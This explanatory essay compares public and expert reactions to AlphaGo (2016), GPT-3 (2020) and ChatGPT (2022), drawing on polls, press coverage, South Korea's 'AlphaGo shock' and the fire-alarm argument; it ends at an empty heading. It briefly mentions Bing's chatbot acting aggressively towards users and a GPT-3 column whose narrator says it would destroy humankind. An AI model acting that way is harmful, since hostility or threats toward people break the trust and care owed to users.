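# Why public alarm about AI followed ChatGPT and not AlphaGo or GPT-3

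## What were the three events, and what counts as alarm?

Broad public alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) came to Western countries in 2023, in the months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that people could try online for free. Two earlier AI milestones had not caused comparable worry among the general public in Europe or North America. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and in 2020 OpenAI produced GPT-3, which could write passable news articles. AlphaGo did alarm people in South Korea, and GPT-3 alarmed a small circle of specialists.

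The usual explanations for the difference are that ChatGPT was a bigger leap in ability, was free, spread very fast, or let people talk with it. Another is that the alarm was actually caused by OpenAI's stronger model GPT-4, which came slightly later, and the many expert warnings around it. These explanations are hard to separate because ChatGPT differed from its predecessors in nearly all of these ways at once.

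### The systems and who could use them

AlphaGo was a program that could only play Go. It combined neural networks, trained on human games and on games against copies of itself, with a search through possible sequences of moves. According to Google DeepMind, it first beat a professional in October 2015, when it defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. The company estimates that over 200 million people watched the match, but they had no way to use AlphaGo themselves.

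GPT-3 is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. More interestingly, a user could give it a new task by typing out some examples, between 10 and 100 in most of the tests, and the model would continue the pattern. Earlier models usually needed extra training on thousands of labelled examples for each task. GPT-3 translated, answered trivia questions and did three-digit sums this way, and human judges had trouble telling its news articles from those written by people.

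Few people could try GPT-3 for themselves. In June 2020, OpenAI (2020) offered it through an API, an interface that lets software developers send requests to a model and pay by use. People had to apply to join the private beta, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that only qualified customers would get in. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list seventeen months later, in November 2021, but only for developers in supported countries.

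ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview and made it free. Users could converse with it and ask follow-up questions. It was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 family that had finished its main training early that year. OpenAI then put the model through instruction tuning, further training that makes a language model do what a person asks instead of just continuing a text. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored answers, then adjusted the chatbot towards answers that scored well. In the launch post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense.

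OpenAI released GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated US bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. Access was narrower than for ChatGPT. According to Popular Science's *The next version of ChatGPT is live*, people needed a paid ChatGPT Plus subscription or a place on the API waiting list, although Microsoft revealed at the same time that Bing users had already been talking to the new model.

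### What counts as alarm

People use "alarm about AI" to mean at least four things: attention, use, concern about everyday harms, and fear of catastrophe. Attention shows up in searches, audiences and headlines. Everyday harms include lost jobs, cheating at school and false information. Catastrophe means AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity. A teacher may worry about pupils using AI to write their essays without ever thinking about extinction.

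Public attention can soar without any public use, as it did during the match in Seoul, when no one in the public was using AlphaGo. Google reported that American searches for Go rules and Go boards spiked, that a hashtag about the match drew 200 million page views on the Chinese network Weibo, and that sales of Go boards surged in Korea. The searches aren't evidence of worry either, since someone who looks up the rules of Go probably wants to follow the game.

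Here, public alarm means a measurable rise in the share of ordinary people who say they are worried about AI. Elite alarm means that AI researchers, company leaders, officials or politicians express worry about AI or act on it. The distinction matters partly because elite alarm may cause public alarm. People who hear eminent scientists talk about extinction on the evening news may worry because the scientists do, whatever the latest product can do.

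The best-known American measure of public alarm comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that has tracked since 2021 whether Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The question does not separate concern about everyday harms from concern about catastrophe. Because the series began after both AlphaGo and GPT-3, it cannot show how opinion changed after either one. Any claim that Western publics stayed calm in 2016 and 2020 has to rest on other surveys and indirect signs, and deserves less confidence than a claim about 2023.

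### The fire-alarm argument

The greater alarm after ChatGPT is puzzling only if AlphaGo and GPT-3 had also given people some reason to worry. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, considered whether AlphaGo had. Some people had predicted that computers would master problems like Go only shortly before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo did show that fairly general methods went further than expected. But he conceded that anyone could reply that Go had merely turned out to be easier than it looked, as chess had when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He expected that people could dispute every later milestone in the same way, so no event short of AGI itself would serve as a "fire alarm".

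He used the phrase in a precise sense, taken from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. The psychologists asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone and 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who had been told to look unconcerned. The researchers also tested eight groups of three real students, and in five groups nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

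If each of three students had acted independently and been as likely to respond as a student alone (75%), the chance that none of them responded would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. At least one person should therefore have raised the alarm in about 98% of groups, but someone did in only three of the eight.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, and takes their calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. On his account, a fire alarm helps by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so a person can walk out without embarrassment. It has this effect even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is a stronger sign of fire. He predicted that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that worked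 like a fire alarm. If a general panic did come, he expected it to be set off by something like a Hollywood film, to focus on fairly trivial risks, and to have little to do with how near the danger was.

So a jump in worry in the polls would not by itself prove him wrong. Millions of people can become more worried and still disagree about whether AGI is near, and still feel foolish bringing it up at work.

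Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubted that even literal fire alarms work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a real alarm also rang, and the people sitting among actors still stayed put. Grace expected concern about AI to grow as most concerns do, through accumulating evidence, wider discussion and a few people who speak up early despite the embarrassment. If so, worry should grow over years, and looking for the one event that triggered it may be partly misguided.

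Grace also noted that Latané and Darley themselves leaned towards a slightly different mechanism, in which relaxed companions keep people from seeing the smoke as dangerous. If embarrassment was holding people back in 2023, a respectable warning could let them express worry they already felt, but if they had not seen AI as a danger, something had to change how they saw it. A poll would show the same rise in reported worry either way.

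The smoky-room study tested a few dozen students, so its result may not generalize far. *Bystander Effect*, a 2019 article in *Psychology Today*, describes newer research which found that people in need are more likely to get help when more bystanders are present. Each bystander may hold back a little, but there are more of them who could help. This research concerns rescuing a stranger, not judging an ambiguous threat, so it doesn't contradict the smoke result. It is still a reason not to assume that crowds, let alone whole countries, are normally paralyzed.

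A later version of Yudkowsky's argument appears in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed after claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. According to this version, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early. Others rightly dismiss it, but they keep dismissing it later, when it may have become true. If this were the only effect, specialists' worries about GPT-3 and the LaMDA affair should have made the public harder to alarm by the end of 2022. That fits poorly with the events of 2023, at least for general worry about AI.

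### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the capability jump | Worry rises after the largest improvements, whether or not the public can use the system | A large jump with no rise in worry, or a rise after a small one |
| Free access | Worry starts when ordinary people can try a system at no cost, and those who try it worry more | Users who are calmer than non-users |
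| Fast adoption | Worry grows with the number of users, and reaches people who only see colleagues or children using the system | A system with very many users that left worry flat |
| Chat format | Worry follows systems that people can talk with, even fairly weak ones | Popular earlier chatbots that worried hardly anyone |
| GPT-4 and the expert warnings | Worry stays near its old level until March 2023 and then climbs | A clear rise before GPT-4 |

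The explanations are compatible with one another. In particular, capability may matter only once people can perceive it. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ordinary reader of AI news to a spectator beside a racetrack who can't tell a car going 150 miles an hour from one going 400. If that is right, free access and a chat window could have raised alarm by letting people see a jump in capability that had already happened. Grace's gradual build-up competes with all five rows, since it implies no sharp break at any release.

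### Why three cases are not enough

AlphaGo and GPT-3 both lacked free public access, large numbers of direct users, a chat window and expert warnings on the scale of 2023. ChatGPT had the first three from the start or within weeks, and the warnings came soon after. Each of the four therefore fits the pattern perfectly, as would any other feature new in late 2022, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which of them caused the alarm. Circumstances also differed, since GPT-3 appeared in the first spring of the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people had more pressing fears.

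A better test is to compare ChatGPT with systems that share some of its features and lack others. The closest is GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered to developers from March 2022. If raw capability drove alarm, some alarm should have appeared that spring, eight months before ChatGPT. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT had extra training for dialogue and introduced the chat window and free access at the same time.

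Other systems help to separate the effect of conversation from that of free access. VentureBeat reported that Replika, a companion chat app, was among the pilot users of GPT-3 in 2020, so chat built on a strong model predated ChatGPT. LaMDA was a capable chatbot that the general public could not freely use. The image generator DALL·E 2 presumably offered free access without conversation, since *OpenAI Launches AI Dialogue Model ChatGPT* (Curry, 2022) counted ChatGPT as OpenAI's second free-to-access system. GPT-3 was also heavily used before ChatGPT. *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were running on the model, which produced 4.5 billion words a day. Much of that text probably reached readers who had never heard of GPT-3.

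GPT-4's effect on public alarm is hard to isolate because it arrived alongside the expert warnings, and either could have caused a rise in worry during the spring of 2023. It would otherwise be the most useful comparison, since it kept the chat format, raised the capability and put most access behind a payment. Bing's chatbot had also behaved aggressively towards some early users in February, and *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post, suggests that the resulting furore led some sceptics of catastrophic risk to take it more seriously. ChatGPT was therefore more or less the only one of these influences for about ten weeks, from the end of November 2022 to early February 2023, when few pollsters were asking about AI.

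## How did people and governments react to AlphaGo in 2016?

### The match and its audience

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Lee lost the first three, won the fourth and resigned the fifth after about five hours. In *Game Not Over?* (2016), an Associated Press report carried by R&D World, he said he didn't necessarily think the program was better than him, and that the defeat showed his own weaknesses rather than humanity's.

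In South Korea, three major television networks carried the last game of the match live, big screens showed it in downtown Seoul, and the match got more news coverage than North Korean threats of a pre-emptive strike. Lee was famous even among people who didn't play Go, and one report said the whole country was rooting for him. Google estimated that 60 million people in China watched the first game.

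The Western audience was far smaller. The YouTube stream of that first game peaked at 99,896 viewers, according to the match report on the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* page. This counts people watching at one moment, while the Chinese estimate presumably counts everyone who tuned in, so the real gap was smaller than 600 to one. The peak came at 7:31 GMT, about 2:30 a.m. in New York, so most Americans who followed the match probably did so through the next day's news.

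The company's worldwide figure of over 200 million viewers is less certain. Just after the match, Google reported tens of millions of live-stream viewers in China and used the number 200 million only for page views of the Weibo hashtag. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), a tenth-anniversary essay by DeepMind's co-founder, repeats the viewer figure without explaining how viewers were counted. The two numbers may match by coincidence. Either way, the audience was very large and mostly East Asian.

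### Why experts had expected to wait another decade

Computers had mastered chess by looking ahead through many sequences of moves and scoring the positions they led to. Go has far more possible sequences, so researchers assumed the same approach would not get very far. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, told Conn (2016) in *AlphaGo and AI Fears* that human players break the board into parts, analyse each part and then put the parts back together. He said most experts had thought a program would need a new technique to do the same, and nobody had found one.

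According to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020), Go programs had also been stuck at the level of strong amateurs for years, and specialists expected them to need at least ten more years to reach grandmaster level, let alone beat the world's best players.

DeepMind built AlphaGo without the missing technique, and Russell saw nothing radically new in its design. Researchers had considered searching through possible moves for chess as early as 1913, and neural networks date from the 1940s. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, goes back to the 1950s. Even the newest method, which improved the search by playing positions out to the end, was at least a decade old. DeepMind combined these methods in a new way and ran them with more computing power than earlier researchers had.

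AlphaGo combined existing techniques, which arguably made its win more significant for AI in general. Russell concluded that these techniques "may be more powerful than we thought", and was glad that the score had not been 5–0. Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, argued that if combining old components could produce such a large advance, fewer breakthroughs might remain before general AI than people had believed. Her argument is reasonable, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so success at it is weak evidence of how many breakthroughs the less well-defined parts of intelligence require.

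Neither researcher called for an emergency response. Conn reported that AI researchers were not worried that AlphaGo would soon lead to the destruction of humanity. Some did worry about jobs, including Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who did not regard AI as a threat to human existence. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which Krakovna had co-founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology. Even this group stayed fairly calm, so ordinary Western readers probably found little expert alarm in the coverage. Google told the public that it was "still a long way" from a machine with the full range of human abilities.

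People who followed the field were also partly prepared for the result, because DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's victory over the professional Fan Hui in January, about six weeks before the match with Lee. But Lee was a much stronger player than Fan, and Google described the 4–1 score as a surprise to everyone, including itself. The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024) quotes Lee as saying after a defeat that he had never thought he would lose.

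### The "AlphaGo shock" in South Korea

Korean newspapers treated the defeat as a national event. *Now it's personal*, a 2017 South China Morning Post article that looks back on the match, cites a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of artificial intelligence. It also quotes Jeong Ahram, lead Go correspondent for the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, on the mood after one of the losses: "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol."

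The day after the final game, the leading South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo ran an editorial, which appeared in English as Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AlphaGo shock*. It argued that people had paid attention mainly because AlphaGo seemed to play as humans do, sometimes provoking Lee and sometimes retreating. It predicted that AI would help or replace people in other fields sooner than most of them thought. The editorial also presented the shock as a chance for South Korea to catch up with other advanced countries. It said the country lagged behind them because it had concentrated on hardware such as memory chips and neglected software. It called for a long-term national plan, faster investment in research and lessons to prepare young people for AI.

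The best evidence of what ordinary Koreans feared comes from *Us vs. Them* (2017), a study for which Changhoon Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people of varied ages and occupations about AI and the match. The interviewees tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other" comparable to a human being, and they dreaded that it might come back as a threat to human existence.

The Korean study found that most interviewees imagined AI through films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as quoted in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018), a survey of mentions of science fiction in CHI papers. The match may therefore have led people to fear what they had already seen AI do in films. That would help to explain why a program that could only play Go seemed dangerous.

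Interviews with 22 people can show how a fear works but not how common it was. No pollster is known to have asked Koreans the same question before and after the match. Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* reported in 2017 that 76% of South Koreans feared that technological change threatened their jobs, and that nearly nine in ten expected the job market to shrink. Without an earlier survey for comparison, these high figures can't show how much of the worry came from AlphaGo. It is therefore unproven that AlphaGo caused public alarm even in Korea, though the headlines, the interviews and the speed of the official reaction make it very likely.

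Some people responded with enthusiasm. Gizmodo, citing the Korea Herald, reported a surge of interest in Go, with adults and children flocking to academies to learn the game.

### The government's trillion won

On 17 March, two days after the last game, the South Korean government pledged to invest 1 trillion won in AI over five years, somewhat under $1 billion. It was unclear how much of this was new money, so the sum may exaggerate how much the government's spending changed. Officials probably drew at least partly on existing plans, since they are unlikely to have put together a five-year programme in two days. But the timing shows that the government wanted people to see it respond to the match.

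The science ministry presented a strategy for developing the AI industry and promised a broader one on AI and society by the end of the year, which would cover the risks of an automated economy as well as its benefits. *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, by two World Bank specialists, links the ministry's move directly to the public attention that followed Lee's defeat. The government's plans for 2017, as Korea Exposé describes them, were mostly about growth, and included training 6,500 experts in new industries and putting 20.2 billion won, then about $18 million, into joint AI projects with companies.

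The slogan "Fourth Industrial Revolution" helped turn the shock into policy. The World Economic Forum had promoted the idea of such a revolution, driven by AI, robotics and other technologies, at its Davos meeting shortly before the match. In the conference paper *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, the historian Maeng (2018) argues that this phrase and "AlphaGo shock" were both so vague that different groups could use them to promote their own plans for AI. For example, a politician could use the televised defeat to argue for industrial subsidies, and a university could use it to argue for more places for engineers.

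Some Koreans doubted that the enthusiasm had achieved much. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post in 2017 that investing in AI had become a government catchphrase after the match, but that the country had not trained enough engineers. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor at KAIST, saw little change in the technology itself but thought that the government, businesses and the media had at least begun to see why AI mattered.

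### China watched in larger numbers but with less dread

Go's popularity alone does not explain South Korea's alarm. The game originated in China and had a far larger audience there than in South Korea, but Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening. Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion, told the Associated Press that it was only a matter of time before AI overtook the top players. He thought this was bad for professionals but that the match had been very good publicity for Go.

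China's leaders may have taken AlphaGo more seriously. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that month that Lee's defeat had been a kind of Sputnik moment for Chinese politicians. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had convinced many Americans that their country was falling behind.

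This testimony comes from people in a position to know, but it doesn't show that China would have had no plan without the match. Chinese companies such as Baidu were already investing heavily in AI, and the government had its own reasons to support them. AlphaGo had also beaten Ke Jie in China in May 2017, two months before the plan came out, which must have made the subject hard to ignore. The match with Lee seems more likely to have raised AI's priority in Beijing than to have put it on the agenda. The comparison with Sputnik also implies worry about a rival's lead rather than about machines getting out of control.

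### The United States and Britain

The US and British governments were paying more attention to AI in 2016 than before, but through routine policy work, and neither responded to the match with anything like South Korea's pledge. The White House held public workshops on AI in the middle of the year and published a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. That same month, a House of Commons committee reported on its inquiry into robotics and AI and recommended a standing commission to study the technology's social, ethical and legal implications.

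In the West, the match made the front page of The New York Times, and the physicist Marcelo Gleiser complained in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?* of a "near-apocalyptic" tone in the news. Coverage of AI over the longer term was more optimistic. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) studied more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. Fast and Horvitz picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three readers per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was about AI and mark any specific hopes or fears.

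Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. AI coverage grew sharply from late 2009, and some fears grew faster than the coverage did. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s, and the fear that AI would take jobs also rose sharply. But fear of losing control was still rare, with 231 mentions in the whole collection. Even that number is probably too high, because the researchers counted a fear even if only one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on fear of military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs counted did not express that fear.

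The study can't isolate AlphaGo's effect because it groups articles by year and ends two months after the match. It does show that worry about losing control of AI was growing before the match. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had both issued widely reported warnings in 2014. Fast and Horvitz also found a similar rise in this fear in Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015, so the trend was not limited to one newspaper's writers.

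A British survey found much more alarm, but this probably wasn't a reaction to Lee's defeat. According to Conn, the British Science Association published the results in the week the match ended, with 36% of the public seeing AI as a threat to humanity and 60% fearing that it would take jobs. *Us vs. Them* and Fast and Horvitz both date the survey to 2015. If they are right, everyone answered before the match took place. Even if the results first came out in March 2016, most of the interviews were likely done before the match, because pollsters need time to collect and process answers.

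The survey is more useful as a baseline, because more than a third of British respondents were already willing to call AI a threat to humanity when hardly any of them had used a system like AlphaGo. An American poll by Monmouth University also asked about fears of AI in 2015. Some people in Western countries were therefore worried about AI before ChatGPT, and later polls have to be judged against a starting point well above zero. However, people may agree with a worrying statement when a pollster reads it to them and then not think about the subject again for months.

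### Why the alarm stayed regional

South Koreans knew enough about Go to be impressed. Practical Ethics' *a sad victory* (2019) puts the number of players in the country at about eight million, which is nearly one person in six. Players often explain a good move by saying that it felt right, so many people saw the game as a test of intuition, which they expected machines to lack. A Korean article, *AlphaGo Case Study* (2017), compares the match to an extended version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Here the spectators were the judges, relying on knowledge built up over many years. Most Americans and Europeans had no such knowledge, so they could read that a computer had won but couldn't see for themselves why the moves were remarkable.

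That explains the difference between Korea and the West better than the difference between Korea and China. Lee's nationality probably matters more for the comparison with China. Korean viewers had spent a week supporting a celebrity from their own country, in their own capital, against a foreign company's program. Korea Exposé argues that this made AI personal for them. Chinese viewers could watch the same games without seeing a compatriot lose. The comparison is uncertain because the two countries also differed in their press and politics, and Chinese editors had less freedom to choose what they printed.

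Another possible reason is that people had no product to try. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, notes that even the Go players whose game AlphaGo had changed had no access to it. After 15 March, an office worker in London or Chicago still had no contact with it and no reason to think that a colleague might be using it. But South Koreans had no access to it either. If the Korean alarm was real, public alarm doesn't require free access or a chat window, and a televised defeat can be enough if the audience understands the game and cares who wins.

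Access may have more to do with whether a new system keeps people's attention. Go players, for example, had a reason to stay interested. Minocher studied more than 800 posts from an online Go forum between 2016 and 2020, most of them by North Americans, and found that players moved beyond awe and fear of AlphaGo. They argued over DeepMind's account of its achievement and supported Leela Zero, an alternative program they could use themselves. Lee took longer to recover, and few people outside professional Go had lost anything comparable to what he had. He retired three years after the match, convinced that people could no longer compete, and told The New York Times in 2024 that losing had felt like the collapse of his entire world.

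A board game was also easy to dismiss. People who had seen a computer win at chess in 1997 with little effect on daily life could reasonably expect the same again. AlphaGo was much more worrying to those who accepted Krakovna's argument that few breakthroughs might remain, but following that argument required some knowledge of how the program worked. To fear for their jobs, workers similarly had to imagine that a machine that placed stones on a board could lead to one that wrote reports or handled complaints.

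In South Korea, where many people did make that leap, the fear soon mixed with worry about national decline. The country depended on exporting manufactured goods, and Google's success suggested that the next profitable technology would belong to another country. Although fear of AI itself gave the government some reason to restrain the technology, the worry about falling behind gave it a reason to build faster, and it mostly chose to build. China's 2017 plan had the same aim.

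## Who was alarmed by GPT-3 in 2020?

### The release

GPT-3 had no equivalent of AlphaGo's match in Seoul. OpenAI put the research paper online on 28 May 2020 without a blog post or a press campaign. It sank "almost without a trace", according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen began in 2020 and has since revised. The little public discussion the paper got was mostly dismissive.

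The API followed on 11 June, for invited testers only. A few people experimented with it that month, but the excitement came in mid-July, when OpenAI began letting in selected applicants, who posted their results on Twitter. The web developer Sharif Shameem got GPT-3 to write the code for web pages from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon". An investor at the venture capital firm Founders Fund used GPT-3 to help write an investment memo, according to *Generation Text*, a newsletter item on the demonstrations. The developer Mckay Wrigley built an app in three hours that simulated conversations with historical figures. The app spread quickly, but it was already offline for an OpenAI security review when Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* described it.

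GPT-3 hardly changed between May and July, but by July outsiders could try it and show other people what it did. Branwen also thought the results drew public notice only after this limited opening. Access, rather than any new ability, therefore seems to have brought the attention. But most of the people paying attention worked in technology, and they were mostly delighted.

### The queue for access

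OpenAI received tens of thousands of applications for the API within months. In September 2020 it reported tens of thousands of applicants for its separate academic programme as well. The programme had started with a very limited number of researchers and was giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a prominent critic of language models, was among those who could not get access to GPT-3. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests indefinitely while giving the media wide access. They called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their tests for them.

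Members of the public could also exchange text with GPT-3 in 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text-based adventure game that ran on a version of the model, if they knew the game offered this access. The philosopher Raphaël Millière used it to get a reply to some philosophers' essays about GPT-3. Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* reports that Millière found the result remarkable but thought the game was no substitute for systematic tests through the API.

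OpenAI's rules discouraged anything more direct. Developers had to pass a review before their applications could go live, and one question was how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered products especially open to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, as a free, general-purpose chatbot would have done.

By March 2021, OpenAI reported that tens of thousands of developers were building on its platform. It ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, crediting better safeguards, including a free filter for harmful content. People still had to sign up as developers, which few outside the software industry had reason to do.

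### The press and the philosophers

On 20 July 2020, MIT Technology Review published *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, whose headline also called the model "completely mindless". The article praised the model's range, from guitar tabs to a pastiche of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome, but called it mindless because it seemed to glue together snippets of text from the internet and still made ridiculous mistakes. The misuses it mentioned were misinformation and cheating on homework. The closest thing to alarm came from the video-game programmer John Carmack, who felt a "slight shiver" at the discovery that GPT-3 could sort of write code.

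Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tweeted the day before that the "GPT-3 hype is way too much." He said the model had serious weaknesses and was only a very early glimpse of how AI would change the world.

Some of the sharper criticism concerned bias. Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, attacked a tweet generator built on GPT-3 for producing harmfully biased sentences, and suggested that OpenAI might have released the API too soon. Altman replied that OpenAI shared the concern, and that this was a big part of why it was starting with a limited test. This was mild alarm among elites about the harm GPT-3 might do to people that year.

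Later in July, nine philosophers wrote short essays for the blog Daily Nous. Their collection, *Philosophers On GPT-3* by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, contains more discussion of the long-term future. David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, saw "hints of general intelligence" in GPT-3 because it could do passable work in many fields without special training for any of them. He thought that analysing the statistics of language might be a "mindless path" to AGI. He thought human-level AGI was probably still decades away, but that the timelines were getting shorter. He also wrote that one ethical reason to ask whether anyone should develop GPT-3 was that it could lead to AGI.

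Other contributors were calmer. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-3 was not a human-level AI and did worse than people on most tasks. Carlos Montemayor described "GPT-3 anxiety", the fear that machines might have the linguistic abilities people regard as the pinnacle of human intelligence, but he thought systems like GPT-3 were still far from genuine communication. That September, a neuroscientist argued in Bangor University's *AI called GPT-3 can write like a human* (2020) that if the goal was to build a system that thinks, "we are nowhere near".

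Marcus and Davis counted hundreds of media outlets that had written about GPT-3 by late August 2020, and The New York Times published *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) in November. But this coverage didn't make GPT-3 widely known. Daily Nous later wrote that most of its readers had not heard of GPT-3 in July 2020 and had no idea what a large language model was. Those readers were largely academic philosophers, and the general public presumably knew even less.

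### The Guardian's robot columnist

The Guardian probably introduced more ordinary readers to GPT-3 than the philosophers did. On 8 September 2020 it ran an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, worked with Liam Porr, a computer science student who had already fooled readers of the technology site Hacker News with a GPT-3 blog post. They asked GPT-3 for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI and supplied an opening paragraph. Porr generated eight essays, and Fontanella-Khan combined the most thought-provoking parts into one.

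The result was less reassuring than the brief required. Its robot narrator denied wanting to wipe out humans, but then said it would not be able to avoid destroying humankind.

Readers shared the Guardian's GPT-3 article more than 46,000 times, and it became one of the site's ten most-read articles, according to *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020). However, the experts who objected were worried about hype. According to The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), nobody could tell how much of the text was the editors' work, because the newspaper had not published GPT-3's eight original outputs. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, called the exercise "an absolute joke". Charlie Beckett, a media professor at the London School of Economics, thought the article had started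 an interesting debate but disliked the "tired cliché" of scary robots.

The number of shares shows that a large audience could see fluent writing by GPT-3 under a headline asking whether they were scared. No obvious panic followed, though the number doesn't show how many readers were frightened, amused or annoyed.

### The case for alarm

Branwen found GPT-3 scary because it was so crude. Its basic design dated from early 2018, and its training was about as simple as possible, using a collection of text small enough to fit on a laptop. OpenAI had mostly just made its predecessor, GPT-2, 117 times larger.

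Many researchers had expected increases in model size to bring smaller and smaller gains, and Branwen had also thought that the gains might be tailing off by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size, and the gains had not tailed off. Its errors in predicting text still followed roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about the same percentage. GPT-3 could also learn tasks from a few examples, an ability that nobody had designed.

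Branwen took this as support for the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that simple neural networks will become ever more intelligent if people make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. This went further than Krakovna's argument after AlphaGo, since Branwen thought there might be hardly any breakthroughs left to make before AGI and the main obstacle would be money. A large company or a government could easily afford the next step. GPT-3 had cost around $5 million to train, and Branwen guessed that a model with trillions of parameters might cost between $10 million and $100 million.

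The argument's weak step is inferring greater intelligence from lower error. Researchers can use a smooth curve to predict how well a larger model will guess the next word, but not which abilities will come with the improvement, or when. Branwen acknowledged this and asked how anyone could predict what would emerge. Still, the argument gave people a reason to worry about GPT-3's successors even if GPT-3 itself was not very good.

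The essay was also scathing about experts who sounded calm. Branwen argued that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens and would make the same reassuring statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. If so, their calm was no better evidence than the calm of the actors in the smoke-filled room. But Branwen wrongly doubted that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race.

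Some people who read GPT-3's output changed their forecasts. One was a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed the dangers of advanced AI for years. Responding to the post *GPT-3 fiction samples*, the commenter reported moving from a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. If the chance is the same every year, the earlier forecast implies about a 16% chance within the first 10 years, so the commenter had roughly tripled their estimate for that period.

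Another reader thought people would look back on GPT-3 as the "Wright brothers" moment for AGI. A third was impressed that GPT-3 inferred it should produce Harry Potter parodies in different styles, which seemed to require some kind of reasoning. This reader added that if it was only mimicry, mimicry could achieve more than expected.

One commenter panicked briefly, then took it back after deciding that GPT-3 was about as good as they should have expected after GPT-2. They had already put the chance of AGI within 20 years at perhaps 20%. Alarm seems to have depended on how surprised people were as well as on what the system could do. That helps explain why specialists disagreed about the same samples, but it makes the public's calm more puzzling, because people who had never heard of GPT-2 should have been more surprised than anyone.

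These comments show that GPT-3 alarmed some well-informed people. They can't show how many, since people who already worried about AI were more likely to be on the forum, and those whose views hadn't changed had less reason to comment.

### A call to pull the fire alarm

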